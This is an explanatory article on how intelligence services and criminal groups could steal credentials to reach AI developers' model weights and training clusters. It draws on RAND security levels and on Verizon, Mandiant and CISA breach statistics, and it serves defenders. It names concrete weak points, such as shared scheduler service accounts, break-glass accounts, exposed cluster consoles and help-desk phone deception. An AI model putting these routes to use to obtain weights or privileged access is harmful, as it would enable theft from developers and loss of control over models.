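# How State Actors Obtain Credentials for AI Training Infrastructure and Model Weights

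## Credentials, privileged accounts and the actors who seek them

A credential is anything a computer system accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, a cryptographic key, or the data that keeps a browser logged in. Intruders often enter a network with a stolen credential instead of attacking its software, because a valid credential gives them the owner's access and makes their activity look like the owner's in the logs. At a company that develops advanced AI, some accounts give access to the machines that train its models and to the finished models. Foreign intelligence services and criminal groups both have reasons to want those accounts, though their reasons partly differ.

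### How a login works

A login has three steps. First, the user proves an identity by giving an account name and showing control of a secret or device that belongs to it. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards institute's rules for government systems, describe the aim of this step as establishing only that the person asking for access is a subscriber the system already knows. Multifactor authentication requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code from a phone or a physical key. In many companies a single system, the identity provider, makes this check for all the others and sends them the result. Employees then need only one login, but an intruder who controls the identity provider can pose as any of them.

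After login, the server issues a session token, which the browser stores and sends with each later request so that the user doesn't have to enter a password for every page. Under NIST's current rules, a session continues on the basis of possession of this secret. Many tokens work for whoever holds them, so someone who copies one from a laptop can skip the entire login, including the second factor. NIST's *Session Management*, guidance to an earlier edition of the rules, counts a session secret as one factor even where the login required two. It recommends keeping tokens short-lived, sending them only over protected connections, and making users log in again, sooner if they have been idle. The current rules add that such a token should not survive a restart of the device.

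The last step is to check permissions. The token identifies an account, and a separate set of rules determines what that account may read, change or delete. A thief who takes over a junior engineer's login gets only that engineer's permissions, and usually has to look for a way to expand them or to reach an account with more access.

### Personal, service and administrator accounts

A personal account belongs to one employee, and its activity roughly follows that person's working day. A service account belongs to a program, such as one that feeds data to a training run or saves copies of a half-trained model to storage. Ordinary multifactor authentication does not apply because no one is there to answer a phone prompt, so the program usually proves its identity with a stored key or token. That key may still work after the employee who created it has left. An administrator account is for changing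 the systems themselves. Its holder can create accounts, reset passwords, edit permissions and often switch off logging.

Thieves look for privileged accounts, which can be of any of these types. A privileged account can read or change sensitive systems, or grant such access to others. Privileged accounts include all administrator accounts, service accounts that read model weights, the personal accounts of researchers who are allowed to copy files out of the training cluster, and the accounts of help-desk employees who can reset other people's logins.

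### What the accounts open

Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and they hold nearly everything the developer paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, is the usual reference on protecting them. It describes the weights as the result of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, stored in one file or set of files. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. According to the report, a thief would need only two more things to run a stolen copy. One is computing power, which the report estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The other is the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, which the thief might infer from the weights themselves.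 These prices are from 2024, but training a model costs so much more than running one that the argument does not depend on the exact figures.

A copy of the weights also lacks most of the developer's safeguards. When customers use a model through the developer's service, the developer can screen their requests, log them and close abusive accounts. These controls run on the developer's servers, outside the model, so they don't apply to someone who runs a copy on other hardware. A copy does keep its training to refuse some requests, but whoever holds the weights can weaken that by training the model further. The developer cannot recall a copy. RAND counts one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

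The size of the weights helps the defender, because frontier models take up terabytes and moving that much data out of a building attracts attention. Research code and know-how lack this protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND work to the techniques developers use to make models better or cheaper, some of which fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. Between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give the thief one working model at once, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A state with its own AI industry may therefore value an account that can read the code repository as highly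 as one that can read the weights.

An account with write access brings a further danger, because its holder could tamper with a training run or the finished weights. The trade publication SecurityWeek warned that altered weights can make a model's output wrong or even dangerous. A training cluster holds intermediate copies of the weights, the code that produces them and the controls of the run, which makes it a target in its own right.

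### Who wants them

Intelligence services collect information for a government, and might want an AI developer's weights, its research, or hidden access for later use. They have good reason to stay unnoticed, since discovery ends the access. State-sponsored groups have similar aims but are not always part of the government. Some are contractors, and others are hackers whom a state pays, directs or shelters. Criminal groups want money, so they lock a company's files or threaten to publish them, and sell what they cannot use. Access brokers specialise in obtaining working logins to many companies, which they sell to buyers who then do not need to know how to break in.

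In practice these actors are hard to tell apart, because all of them can use the same stolen login. A state may buy one from a broker, or send a contractor who also steals for private gain. Criminals also take more than customer records and bank details. The group Lapsus$, for example, took source code from Microsoft in 2022 through what Microsoft described as limited access. A thief who lacks the computing power to exploit a stolen AI technique can sell the technique to someone who has that power, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. Finding a criminal's tools on a developer's network therefore does not rule out a state as the final customer.

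Outsiders can only guess at the size of state hacking efforts from scattered figures. Nevo and colleagues at RAND report that American agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, that North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year on such operations, and that an FBI director implied China has more than 175,000 hackers. The last figure warrants some care because it comes from testimony to the congressional committee that sets the FBI's budget. National security experts also told the RAND team that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks that they knew of had never become public, so a count of known cases will overstate the importance of criminals relative to states.

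### Operational capacities and security levels

Nevo and colleagues sort attacks by the effort behind them so that they don't have to consider each country and gang separately. They define five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and five corresponding security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given security level can withstand attacks of the corresponding capacity.

| Operational capacity | Effort behind one operation | Typical attackers | Matching level |
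|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority work | SL2 |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer means but real access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
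| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources such as the interception of communications | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on a handful of targets | SL5 |

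The classes describe operations, not organisations. One intelligence service can mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another, and a skilled criminal group's operation counts as OC2 if it attacks targets at random. Each class includes the abilities of those below it.

RAND estimates that the leading cyber nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so these operations are routine for them, and the state threat in the table starts below OC5. A developer at SL3 can likely stop a criminal syndicate or a resentful employee, but would need SL4 for similar assurance against an ordinary operation by a leading intelligence service. The definition of SL5 offers weaker assurance than those of the lower levels. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the matching attacks (for SL2 and SL4, most of them), while an SL5 system "could plausibly be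 claimed to thwart most" of them. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

RAND groups insiders, people with legitimate access who misuse it willingly or under pressure, with criminal syndicates in OC3 because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. An outsider who has taken over an employee's account can do what the employee could do, so measures that restrain a dishonest employee also restrain the outsider. The SL2 benchmark leaves insiders out of its threat model, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 is the first level designed on the assumption that someone hostile may already have valid access.

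The levels are also narrow in scope, because the 2024 report covers the theft of weights but not tampering with a model or the protection of code and training data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore split the scale into weight security levels (WSL), which are the original levels, and insight security levels (ISL), which cover research know-how. A company could reasonably aim for both WSL4 and ISL2, and a claim to have reached "SL3" means little unless the company says what it is protecting.

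### Where the classes come from

The scale rests on expert judgement and has not been tested through attacks on real companies. The RAND team interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists, security staff from leading AI companies and two experts on insider threats, and also drew on published cases and workshops.

The team listed 38 routes by which an attacker might get closer to the weights. For each route and each operational capacity, experts estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with SL1 protection, and the team converted each estimate into a score from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (above 80 percent). The team then assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on the route it blocks. For instance, placing an agent in the company as a job candidate scored 1 for OC1 to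 OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, so by this rule the defences against it belong in SL4. The team adjusted the results after further rounds of consultation.

A score of 1 can still mean a substantial risk, because it covers anything up to one chance in five and refers to a single attempt. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the odds, but the rule for assigning defences does not account for the number of attempts. Each score is the team's judgement of the "center of mass" of expert opinion, not a strict average. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers.

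The experts disagreed relatively little about weaker attackers and ordinary digital attacks, including the compromise of credentials, but a great deal about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously obstruct an OC5 operation. The estimates for credential theft are therefore better supported than those for, say, electronic eavesdropping, and the line between SL4 and SL5 is a compromise between people who disagreed about its basis.

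The OC classes measure effort in people, months and dollars, but AI is changing what a given amount of effort can achieve. An earlier RAND study had found no statistically significant benefit when people attempted hacking tasks with an AI model's help. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that by April 2026 AI agents had made such capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. RAND's 2026 report on research know-how nevertheless reprints the 2024 OC definitions unchanged. If agents can do part of the work of the ten professionals in OC3, more actors can mount an operation of that class than the headcount implies, and a developer that chose its security level based on who could attack it in 2024 has reason to reassess that choice.

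## Finding the accounts that can reach the weights

To protect the right accounts, a developer first has to know which ones can reach the weights. It can start with the permissions on the storage that holds the weights, which show who may read the files, but these omit people who can get to the files through another account. An engineer without permission to read the weights might be able to change a program that has it, and an administrator might be able to reset the login of a colleague who has it.

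From SL2 upwards, RAND's benchmarks treat direct access to the weights as sensitive, along with any code that can access them and any code or configuration file that affects the system's security. A security team at SL2 tracks which people, devices, services, roles and processes can access which resources, and frequently removes permissions that nobody needs any more.

The team can build this inventory by working backwards from the weights. It first lists the accounts that can read any copy of them. It then adds every account that can take control of one already on the list, whether by resetting its login, reading its stored key or changing the code it runs, and repeats this step for the new entries until it finds no more. The same procedure covers the training run if the team starts from the accounts that can change its code, data or settings. The inventory shows which accounts could reach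 the weights or the training run, but not how hard each route would be.

### Where the copies are

The starting point is harder to fix than it sounds, because a developer keeps the same weights in several places. RAND considered five environments in which a model needs protection:

- **Training**, where the cluster regularly saves checkpoints, copies of the half-trained weights from which a run can resume after a failure.
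- **Research**, where staff work with large models that are already trained, for example by fine-tuning them (training them further for a particular purpose).
- **Internal deployment**, where the developer's own staff use the model.
- **Public API deployment**, where customers' software sends requests to the model over the internet.
- **On-premises deployment**, where a separate organisation runs the model on its own.

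The accounts that can reach the weights differ between training, a public API and an on-premises deployment. In training, most of them belong to researchers and their automated jobs. With a public API, they belong to the engineers who operate the servers, since customers can query the model but cannot access its files. In an on-premises deployment, the host organisation's administrators also have access, and the developer may not know who they are.

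### The layers between a login and the weights

The inventory starts with the identity provider. Its administrators and some help-desk staff can reset passwords and register new second factors. If members of a group can read the weights, anyone who can edit the group also belongs in the inventory, even if they aren't listed in the storage permissions.

Staff devices come next, because a laptop holds its user's session tokens. The accounts that install software on every company laptop can therefore reach all of those sessions. Employees' personal computers can matter too. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a password manager company, where intruders exploited media software on an employee's personal computer. A patch for the software had been available for more than two years. The intruders recorded the employee's password and used it to open sensitive company material.

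Permission to change code in a repository can amount to permission to read the weights. An automated build system tests the code engineers submit and turns it into programs that run under their own service accounts, so an engineer who can change a program's code can act with its permissions. Requiring a second person's approval prevents this only if nobody can bypass it. RAND's SL3 benchmark lists the usual gaps, such as a "force submit" function or direct access to the files behind the approval tool. Repositories can also contain keys left there by mistake, as happened at Toyota and Microsoft, which gives the keys to everyone who can read the code.

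If the developer rents its machines, cloud administrators can change who may read which storage, so they can give themselves access they don't have today. Some can also copy a whole disk or start a new machine under a privileged service account.

The job scheduler assigns work to the cluster's machines. Jobs often run under one shared service account, which must be able to read checkpoints so that interrupted runs can resume. In that case, anyone who can submit a job can read the checkpoints, whatever their own permissions are. Some of the software that manages clusters has also been accessible without an account. RAND reports that hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, left administration consoles for Kubernetes, a common system for running programs on clusters, open to the internet without a password. Flaws in Ray, which many leading AI companies use to spread work across machines,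 let attackers compromise models and reach sensitive data. An inventory of accounts should therefore also list interfaces that don't require a login.

Key stores hold the keys that decrypt the weights. At SL2, RAND recommends encrypting the weights wherever they are stored and keeping all keys in a dedicated management system. A thief then needs both the file and the key, so the inventory can omit accounts that can copy the encrypted files but can't obtain the key. This protection fails if a program automatically decrypts the files for anyone who can run it. The inventory then has to include everyone who can run that program, along with anyone who can edit the key store's rules.

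A long training run leaves many checkpoints, and a late one may be nearly as useful as the finished model. Storage administrators and backup accounts can often read all of them.

Inference servers, which run the finished model, need the weights in usable form to answer requests. The inventory should include engineers who can log in to these servers or install code on them, and sometimes other users of the same hardware. LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024, let one program read data that another had left in a graphics processor's memory, and that data might include weights. At SL3, machines that store weights are not allowed to share hardware with less secure uses.

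Outside suppliers can have access at any of these layers, for instance through support logins or monitoring software with administrator rights. These suppliers may do work unrelated to AI. Intruders reached the retailer Target's customer data, for example, through its heating and ventilation contractor. The SL3 benchmark allows no third-party service to access the weights and requires any supplier that could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer.

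### Emergency accounts and forgotten copies

Organisations usually keep an emergency way in, known as "break glass" access, for when the normal login fails. Experts told RAND that even in systems with several layers of access control and encryption, certain individuals may have this access, sometimes with all the relevant decryption keys. Some of them work in software operations, while others are in the legal department or have access for law enforcement purposes. RAND is particularly worried about this route because it bypasses many defences at once and because some of these departments have little technical experience.

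Emergency accounts are easy to miss. They have to work when the identity provider is down, so they often exist outside it and don't appear in an inventory exported from it. Almost nobody uses them, so they rarely show up in a review of recent logins. The credential may be a password kept in a safe and not assigned to anyone on the staff list. Procedures for people who have lost a security key create similar gaps, as do old login methods that the company never switched off. For example, attackers compromised the software company Citrix through a legacy mail interface. At SL5, RAND recommends having no alternative access and no way to retrieve lost keys.

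Missing a copy of the weights is worse for an inventory than missing an account, because the inventory then leaves out every account that can read that copy. Some copies are deliberate, such as a backup or a research team's working copy that the security team doesn't know about. Others are left over from training or were meant to be temporary. A copy may not keep the original's permissions, so a file that 40 people could read may end up in a folder open to a whole department.

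Other kinds of data have leaked in this way. Uber kept backups of user data in a less secure environment, where attackers found them. In 2023, Microsoft's AI researchers exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through a token that granted access to more storage than they intended. The data included backups of employees' workstations, which contained passwords and keys that could unlock other accounts.

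RAND's SL2 benchmark allows untracked copies if the same protections apply to them, and calls for the developer either to prevent copies that break this rule or to search its network for them regularly. From SL3, duplicating the full weights requires approval from several people, including a key executive. Searches also have to cover files smaller than the original. RAND notes that models still perform decently with four bits per weight, so a compressed copy a quarter the size of a 16-bit original would still be worth stealing.

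### A worked example

Suppose the storage permissions at an invented developer name 40 people who can read the weights, and the company believes that this is the full number. Its security team then works backwards from the files. It finds that jobs on the cluster run under a service account that can read the weights, and that 260 other engineers can run code of their choice under that account. Fifteen identity administrators can reset the login of any of these 300 people. Eight supplier accounts have support access to machines that hold the weights. If nobody belongs to two groups, the true count is 40 + 260 + 15 + 8 = 323, about eight times what the company believed. (This counts only the logins that people use. The service account's own key is one more credential to protect.)

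| Change | Accounts removed | Accounts left |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the list of named readers | 20 | 303 |
| End the suppliers' support access | 8 | 315 |
| Remove the shared service account's permission to read the weights | 260 | 63 |

Cutting the official list in half is the most visible measure, but it removes 6 percent of the accounts that can reach the weights. Changing the permissions of one service account removes 80 percent, and no engineer loses a login. Most jobs continue as before, while the few that need the weights run under a second service account that executes only reviewed code. This works only if the 260 engineers cannot change that code on their own or choose the second account when they submit a job, since either would let them reach the weights again.

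Suppose that each account has a 1 in 500 chance of being taken over by an intruder in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n accounts is taken over is then 1 − 0.998ⁿ. This is about 8 percent for the 40 accounts on the official list, 48 percent for all 323, and 12 percent for the remaining 63. Under these assumptions, a developer that assessed its risk from the official list would underestimate it by a factor of about six. The 1 in 500 is invented, like the other figures in this example, and real takeovers are not independent, since one deceived help desk can expose many accounts together.

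The count also doesn't show that some accounts matter more than others. After the change, the 15 identity administrators make up less than a quarter of the list, yet each may be able to take over the account of any of the 40 named readers. That depends on details such as whether a reader's login also requires a physical key, and whether an administrator can register a replacement key. The administrators' accounts are probably the next ones to review.

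### How few people research can manage with

The 40 named readers remain, and the experts RAND consulted particularly disagreed about how many people should have authorised access. Some strongly asserted that weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts the number sharply, for example to the low tens. Others replied that such a cut would not be necessary, feasible or justified.

The arithmetic above supports the first group, since every extra account gives an intruder another chance and every extra person is another potential insider. The doubt about feasibility is also reasonable, since RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows give users full access to the weights, including those that use popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally). Under a strict limit, people in those fields would have to stop some of their work or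 wait for new tools.

RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run any code they like on the weights, provided the system restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. If the groups didn't overlap, 170 people would have access, far above the low tens, though SL3 is not meant to stop leading intelligence services.

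Part of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's aim as limiting the number of people who can "unilaterally access model weights", and adds that this requires interfaces through which researchers can still do standard machine-learning work. RAND also thinks restricted interfaces can considerably ease the conflict between security and productivity. If researchers can run experiments on a model but cannot take the files away, and anyone who wants to copy them needs a colleague's approval, very few people have unilateral access even though hundreds use the model. A limit in the low tens looks attainable for people who can copy the weights, but much less so for those who experiment on them. Either limit would mean little at the developer in the example until it had dealt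 with the 260 engineers who were never on the list.

### Why more people must know the research

Restricted interfaces help protect weights because people can use a model without reading its files. They can't protect research know-how this way, since a researcher has to understand a training technique to apply or improve it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that techniques used before and during training often require broad access within research teams, and that many must also reach engineers, operations staff and others who put them into practice. The weights can reveal some of these techniques, so the list of people with access to know-how should also include those who can read the weights.

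Know-how also has no single location from which to work backwards. One training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in the memory of the people who developed it. RAND's SL2 rule that weights stay on servers removes laptops from the direct routes to the weights, but no such rule is practical for research that people write, discuss and present on their laptops every day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore dropped the division into five environments and organised their defences around the properties of the know-how and the routes by which it can leak. An inventory for one technique would have to begin with the people who need to know it, and then cover the repositories, documents, mailboxes and chat channels in which they discuss it, so changing one service account would not shorten the list by 80 percent.

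The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which limits each person to the parts of the research their job requires. At ISL2, this is an informal habit of sharing sensitive work only with the teams that need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people, which the access system enforces. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments so that no single insider can collect the whole set, and at ISL5 nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This last rule is especially hard on AI research, where people often have to combine findings from several areas. The experts in this study disagreed along different lines from those who argued over access to the weights. Both sides generally accepted that security was necessary and that strict measures would be a burden, but they differed on whether the protection justified that burden for a particular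 organisation.

Internal AI tools can undo such divisions. Security staff at frontier AI companies have warned that a coding assistant with access to most of the company's code might show users material from compartments they don't belong to. Unless the assistant checks the permissions of the person asking, the inventory has to count all its users as able to read whatever the assistant can read, just as it counts the 260 engineers who share a service account.

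## Estimating how often each route is used and how often it works

An inventory shows which accounts could lead an intruder to the weights, but not how intruders usually take over such accounts. Few companies suffer enough break-ins to learn this from their own experience, so security teams use yearly statistics on breaches at organisations of all kinds. Two collections are especially useful because they sort cases by initial access vector, meaning how the intruder first got in. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, law enforcement agencies and cyber insurance brokers. *M-Trends 2026* covers the investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, carried out in 2025.

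### The main figures

Verizon analysed more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Excluding breaches caused by employees' mistakes or misuse, 31 percent began with a software vulnerability and 13 percent with credential abuse, the most common starting point a year earlier. Mandiant also ranks exploits first, at 32 percent, with stolen credentials at 9 percent.

| First step | Verizon, all breaches | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases | Mandiant, ransomware cases |
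|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited software vulnerability | 31% | 32% | 6% | 27% |
| Stolen or abused credentials | 13% | 9% | 16% | 10% |
| Phishing, mostly by email | 16% | 6% | 15% | – |
| Deception in a live exchange, often by phone | 6% | 11% | 23% | – |
| Foothold left by another group (prior compromise) | – | 10% | – | 30% |
| Password guessing | – | – | – | 20% |
| Insider | left out | 6% | 14% | – |
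| Access through another organisation | – | 5% | 17% | – |

(A dash means that the column has no separate figure for that route. The columns don't add up to 100 percent because the table omits smaller categories.)

These figures understate the role of stolen credentials because they record only the first step of a breach, and an intruder who gets in through a software flaw often needs a login to go further. Verizon found credential abuse at some step in 39 percent of breaches, three times the share in which it came first. Phishing also has its own row, although many phishing messages are meant to collect passwords. The first-step figure is the right one for a developer deciding which entrances to guard, but the 39 percent figure is more relevant to deciding how much to spend on limiting what a stolen login can do.

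The cloud column is probably the closest match for a developer that trains on rented machines. Voice phishing, which means deceiving employees over the phone, is the most common route there, at 23 percent, while exploits drop to 6 percent. Stolen credentials and the two kinds of deception make up 54 percent of cloud cases, compared with 26 percent of all cases. But "cloud" here includes online office software and customer databases. Mandiant links much of the voice phishing to a few criminal groups that stole data from such services for extortion, so the 23 percent partly reflects which campaigns were active that year.

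### Why the two reports differ

The two reports agree closely on exploits, but they draw on different samples. Mandiant counts its own investigations, 17 percent of which were at high-tech companies, more than in any other industry. Verizon also includes publicly disclosed incidents and bulk data on large extortion and espionage campaigns. Neither sample is a random selection of companies, let alone of AI developers.

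Differences in definition affect the figures even more. Verizon found third parties involved in 48 percent of breaches, while Mandiant attributes 5 percent to third-party compromise. Verizon includes breaches through a flaw in a supplier's product, so many of the breaches it records as exploits also count as third-party cases. Mandiant includes only cases in which the intruder broke into one organisation and used that access to reach another.

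Verizon also changed what it counts as credential abuse between its last two reports. In 2026 it added pretexting, in which the intruder invents a story to talk the victim into helping, to the first steps it tracks. Some cases that would previously have counted as credential abuse now count as pretexting. Without this change, the share for credential abuse would have fallen from 22 to 16 percent instead of to 13, so relabelling accounts for about a third of the reported drop.

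Mandiant's "stolen credentials" category typically covers intrusions where the first evidence is a login with valid credentials, so it includes some cases where earlier steps are missing from the records. If a phishing email has been lost, for example, the password it captured looks like any other stolen password. The "prior compromise" category has a similar problem, since it shows that an earlier intrusion made the later one possible, but not how the earlier intruder got in.

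Mandiant's percentages exclude intrusions whose first step is unknown, and even a moderate number of these leaves a wide range of possible values for the true figure. As an invented example, suppose investigators looked into 100 intrusions and identified the first step in 70. Stolen credentials, at 9 percent of the 70, would account for about 6 intrusions. If the other 30 had also begun with stolen credentials, the total would be 36.

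It isn't obvious which routes are most common among the unexplained cases. A login with a valid password leaves little that looks suspicious, so the statistics may undercount credential theft. But some exploits are just as hard to trace. *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher's (2026) summary of Mandiant's findings, explains that espionage groups often attack routers and remote-access devices that have little storage and cannot run the usual security software.

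### A falling share with a rising number of cases

A share can fall while the number of cases rises if the total grows fast enough, as it does in Verizon's figures. A chart from Verizon's 2025 report, reproduced by the security company DomainTools, covers 10,798 breaches. The corresponding total for first steps in the 2026 report is 20,023. The calculation below uses 16 percent for credential abuse in 2026 so that both years follow the same method.

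| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches in the base | 10,798 | 20,023 |
| Share that began with credential abuse | 22% | 16% |
| Resulting number of cases | about 2,400 | about 3,200 |
| Share that began with an exploit | 20% | 31% |
| Resulting number of cases | about 2,200 | about 6,200 |

Credential abuse's share of breaches fell by more than a quarter, but the number of cases rose by about a third. The 2025 base is approximate because it comes from a chart about human involvement in breaches rather than the one about first steps. The finding that cases rose doesn't depend much on the exact base, because the number would have fallen only if the correct base were above about 14,600.

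The data also doesn't show that a third more companies had their credentials abused. The dataset nearly doubled in a year, and Verizon explains that it gained contributors and expanded its bulk collection. A single campaign against a widely used product can add many breaches that all start the same way. Exploits appear to have almost tripled, but some of that growth may also come from how the cases were gathered. To measure a trend, researchers would have to follow the same organisations each year and detect breaches in the same way.

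Shares from a single firm are somewhat easier to compare over time. Mandiant's figure for email phishing fell every year, from 22 percent in 2022 to 17, 14 and then 6 percent in 2025. Three consecutive declines are better evidence of a trend than one sharp drop, such as the fall in stolen credentials from 16 percent in 2024 to 9 percent in 2025. But these figures describe only the mix of cases that reached Mandiant, so they don't show whether criminals sent fewer phishing emails or whether the emails worked less often.

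### Breaches, attempts and the chance of success

A developer has to separate three quantities for each route: its share of breaches, the number of attempts, and the chance that one attempt succeeds. Multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success gives the average number of breaches, so 1,000 attempts with a 1 percent chance each will cause 10 breaches on average. A route's share is its number of breaches divided by the total for all routes, so a high share can come from many attempts that are unlikely to succeed or from a few that are likely to.

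Suppose that intruders send a million phishing emails, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a breach, and make 50 carefully prepared phone calls to help desks, each with a 1 in 10 chance. On average, the emails cause 10 breaches and the calls cause 5, so email accounts for two-thirds of the breaches even though each call is 10,000 times as likely to succeed as each email.

Breach statistics mostly reflect criminals who will take any victim and can therefore use low-effort methods that rarely work. A state intelligence service that wants one particular developer's weights will look for the method most likely to work against that developer, and has the resources to prepare it. A route that accounts for a small share of all breaches may therefore be the most dangerous one for an AI company.

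Few figures exist on attempts because failed ones seldom lead to an investigation. Verizon obtained some data on attempts from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which had taken action against 793 users for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and February 2026. Phishing made up 44 percent of the initial access methods for which these users sought AI help, and exploits made up 32 percent. Yet phishing was the first step in 16 percent of breaches, the same share as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI help may not be making phishing more successful against organisations.

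That is possible, but the evidence is weak. The sample includes only people whom one AI company caught, and someone who asks for help with a phishing email may never send it. The share could also have stayed the same while phishing became more successful, if other routes had become more productive at the same rate.

Simulated attacks come closer to measuring the chance of success. Verizon found that in exercises companies ran on their own staff, the median success rate was 40 percent higher in relative terms for phone calls and text messages than for email, so a rate of 5 percent by email would correspond to 7 percent by phone or text. The comparison is based on only 35 campaigns outside email. In these exercises, as in trials of phishing training, an employee who falls for a simulation has not necessarily given away an account.

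Another approach is to count the accounts that a particular attack could open. Verizon cites data in which 37 percent of organisations had an administrator account without multifactor authentication at a cloud infrastructure provider. For Snowflake, a data-storage service whose customers had suffered a wave of account thefts, the figure was 14 percent. A stolen password may be enough to take over such an account. A developer doesn't need these averages, because it can check every account in its own inventory.

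An organization can also count many of the attempts against it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Fiscal Year 2023 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* (2024) recommends logging all failed logins and passing them to the security team. These logs will miss an unreported call to the help desk or a password tried against a supplier.

Breach statistics also cannot be used to calculate a company's yearly risk of being breached. That calculation requires the number of comparable companies that were not breached, which a collection of 22,000 breaches does not include.

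### What test intrusions add

Tests in which a friendly team tries to break in should provide better estimates, because the team knows about its own failures. CISA and the US Coast Guard ran 143 such assessments in fiscal year 2023, at federal agencies, critical infrastructure operators, and state and local bodies. According to CISA, valid accounts were "responsible for 41% of successful attempts" at gaining initial access. These included accounts with default or weak passwords and former employees' accounts that nobody had removed.

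The 41 percent is the share of successful initial access that came from valid accounts. It is not the chance that an attempt with a valid account will work, because the number of failed attempts is missing. A companion summary, CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024), labels such figures the "success rate" of each technique. But the figures for initial access add up to 100 percent, which separate success rates would do only by coincidence. They also match whole numbers out of 327, with valid accounts producing 135 successes (41.28 percent) and phishing links 86 (26.30 percent).

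The same problem affects the earlier tests. CISA's *FY21 RVA Results* reports that valid accounts provided entry in 51.5 percent of 112 assessments. That would be 57.7 assessments, which is impossible. The listed percentages fit a total of 136 successes, 70 of them with valid accounts.

Between the two years, valid accounts fell from 51.5 to 41.3 percent of successes, but successes with them rose from about 0.6 to 0.9 per assessment. Verizon's figures also showed the share and the count moving in opposite directions. The teams recorded 1.2 successes of all kinds per assessment in the first year and 2.3 in the second. The targets could have become weaker, but the teams may instead have tried more techniques or kept fuller records.

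CISA reports that Coast Guard teams cracked password hashes and reached accounts with administrator rights over the whole network in 89 percent of their assessments. Hashes are the scrambled form in which computer systems usually store passwords, and an intruder can test guesses against them. This figure is closer to a real success rate because it has a clear denominator, but it applies to entire assessments rather than single attempts. An intruder usually needs a foothold in the network before there are any hashes to crack.

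On its *Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* page, CISA advises against generalising from these tests because the sample is too small to be a rigorous statistical representation of the organisations in each sector. The teams also look for the easiest way in, so a technique can have a low share simply because they rarely needed it. An AI developer that has removed default passwords and old accounts would probably do better than the average client in these tests, though perhaps not against a team with more time.

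A developer can get more relevant figures by commissioning its own tests and recording every attempt, including those that fail. It needs many attempts to draw firm conclusions. If testers make 20 independent attempts by one route and all fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Lowering this upper limit to 1 percent would take about 300 consecutive failures. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers as skilled as the testers.

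### What the data cannot show about states

Verizon found state-affiliated actors in close to 15 percent of breaches. Of the 288 threat groups that Mandiant encountered in its 2025 investigations, 16 percent (about 46) pursued espionage, up from 8 percent the year before. Another 37 percent (about 107) had no known motive, and if a quarter of those were spying for a state, the number of espionage groups would rise by more than half. The espionage count also leaves out some groups that work for states, because Mandiant classifies six groups that raise money for the North Korean government as financially motivated.

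Learning how states get in is even harder because intruders can go unnoticed for months. Dwell time is the number of days between an intrusion and its detection. Across all of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024, but for espionage it was 122. Victims that discovered the intrusion themselves did so after a median of 9 days, compared with 25 for those that learned of it from an outside organisation. The median for ransomware was also 9 days, partly because the attackers want to be noticed, and in 44 percent of ransomware cases they told the victim themselves, for example through a ransom demand.

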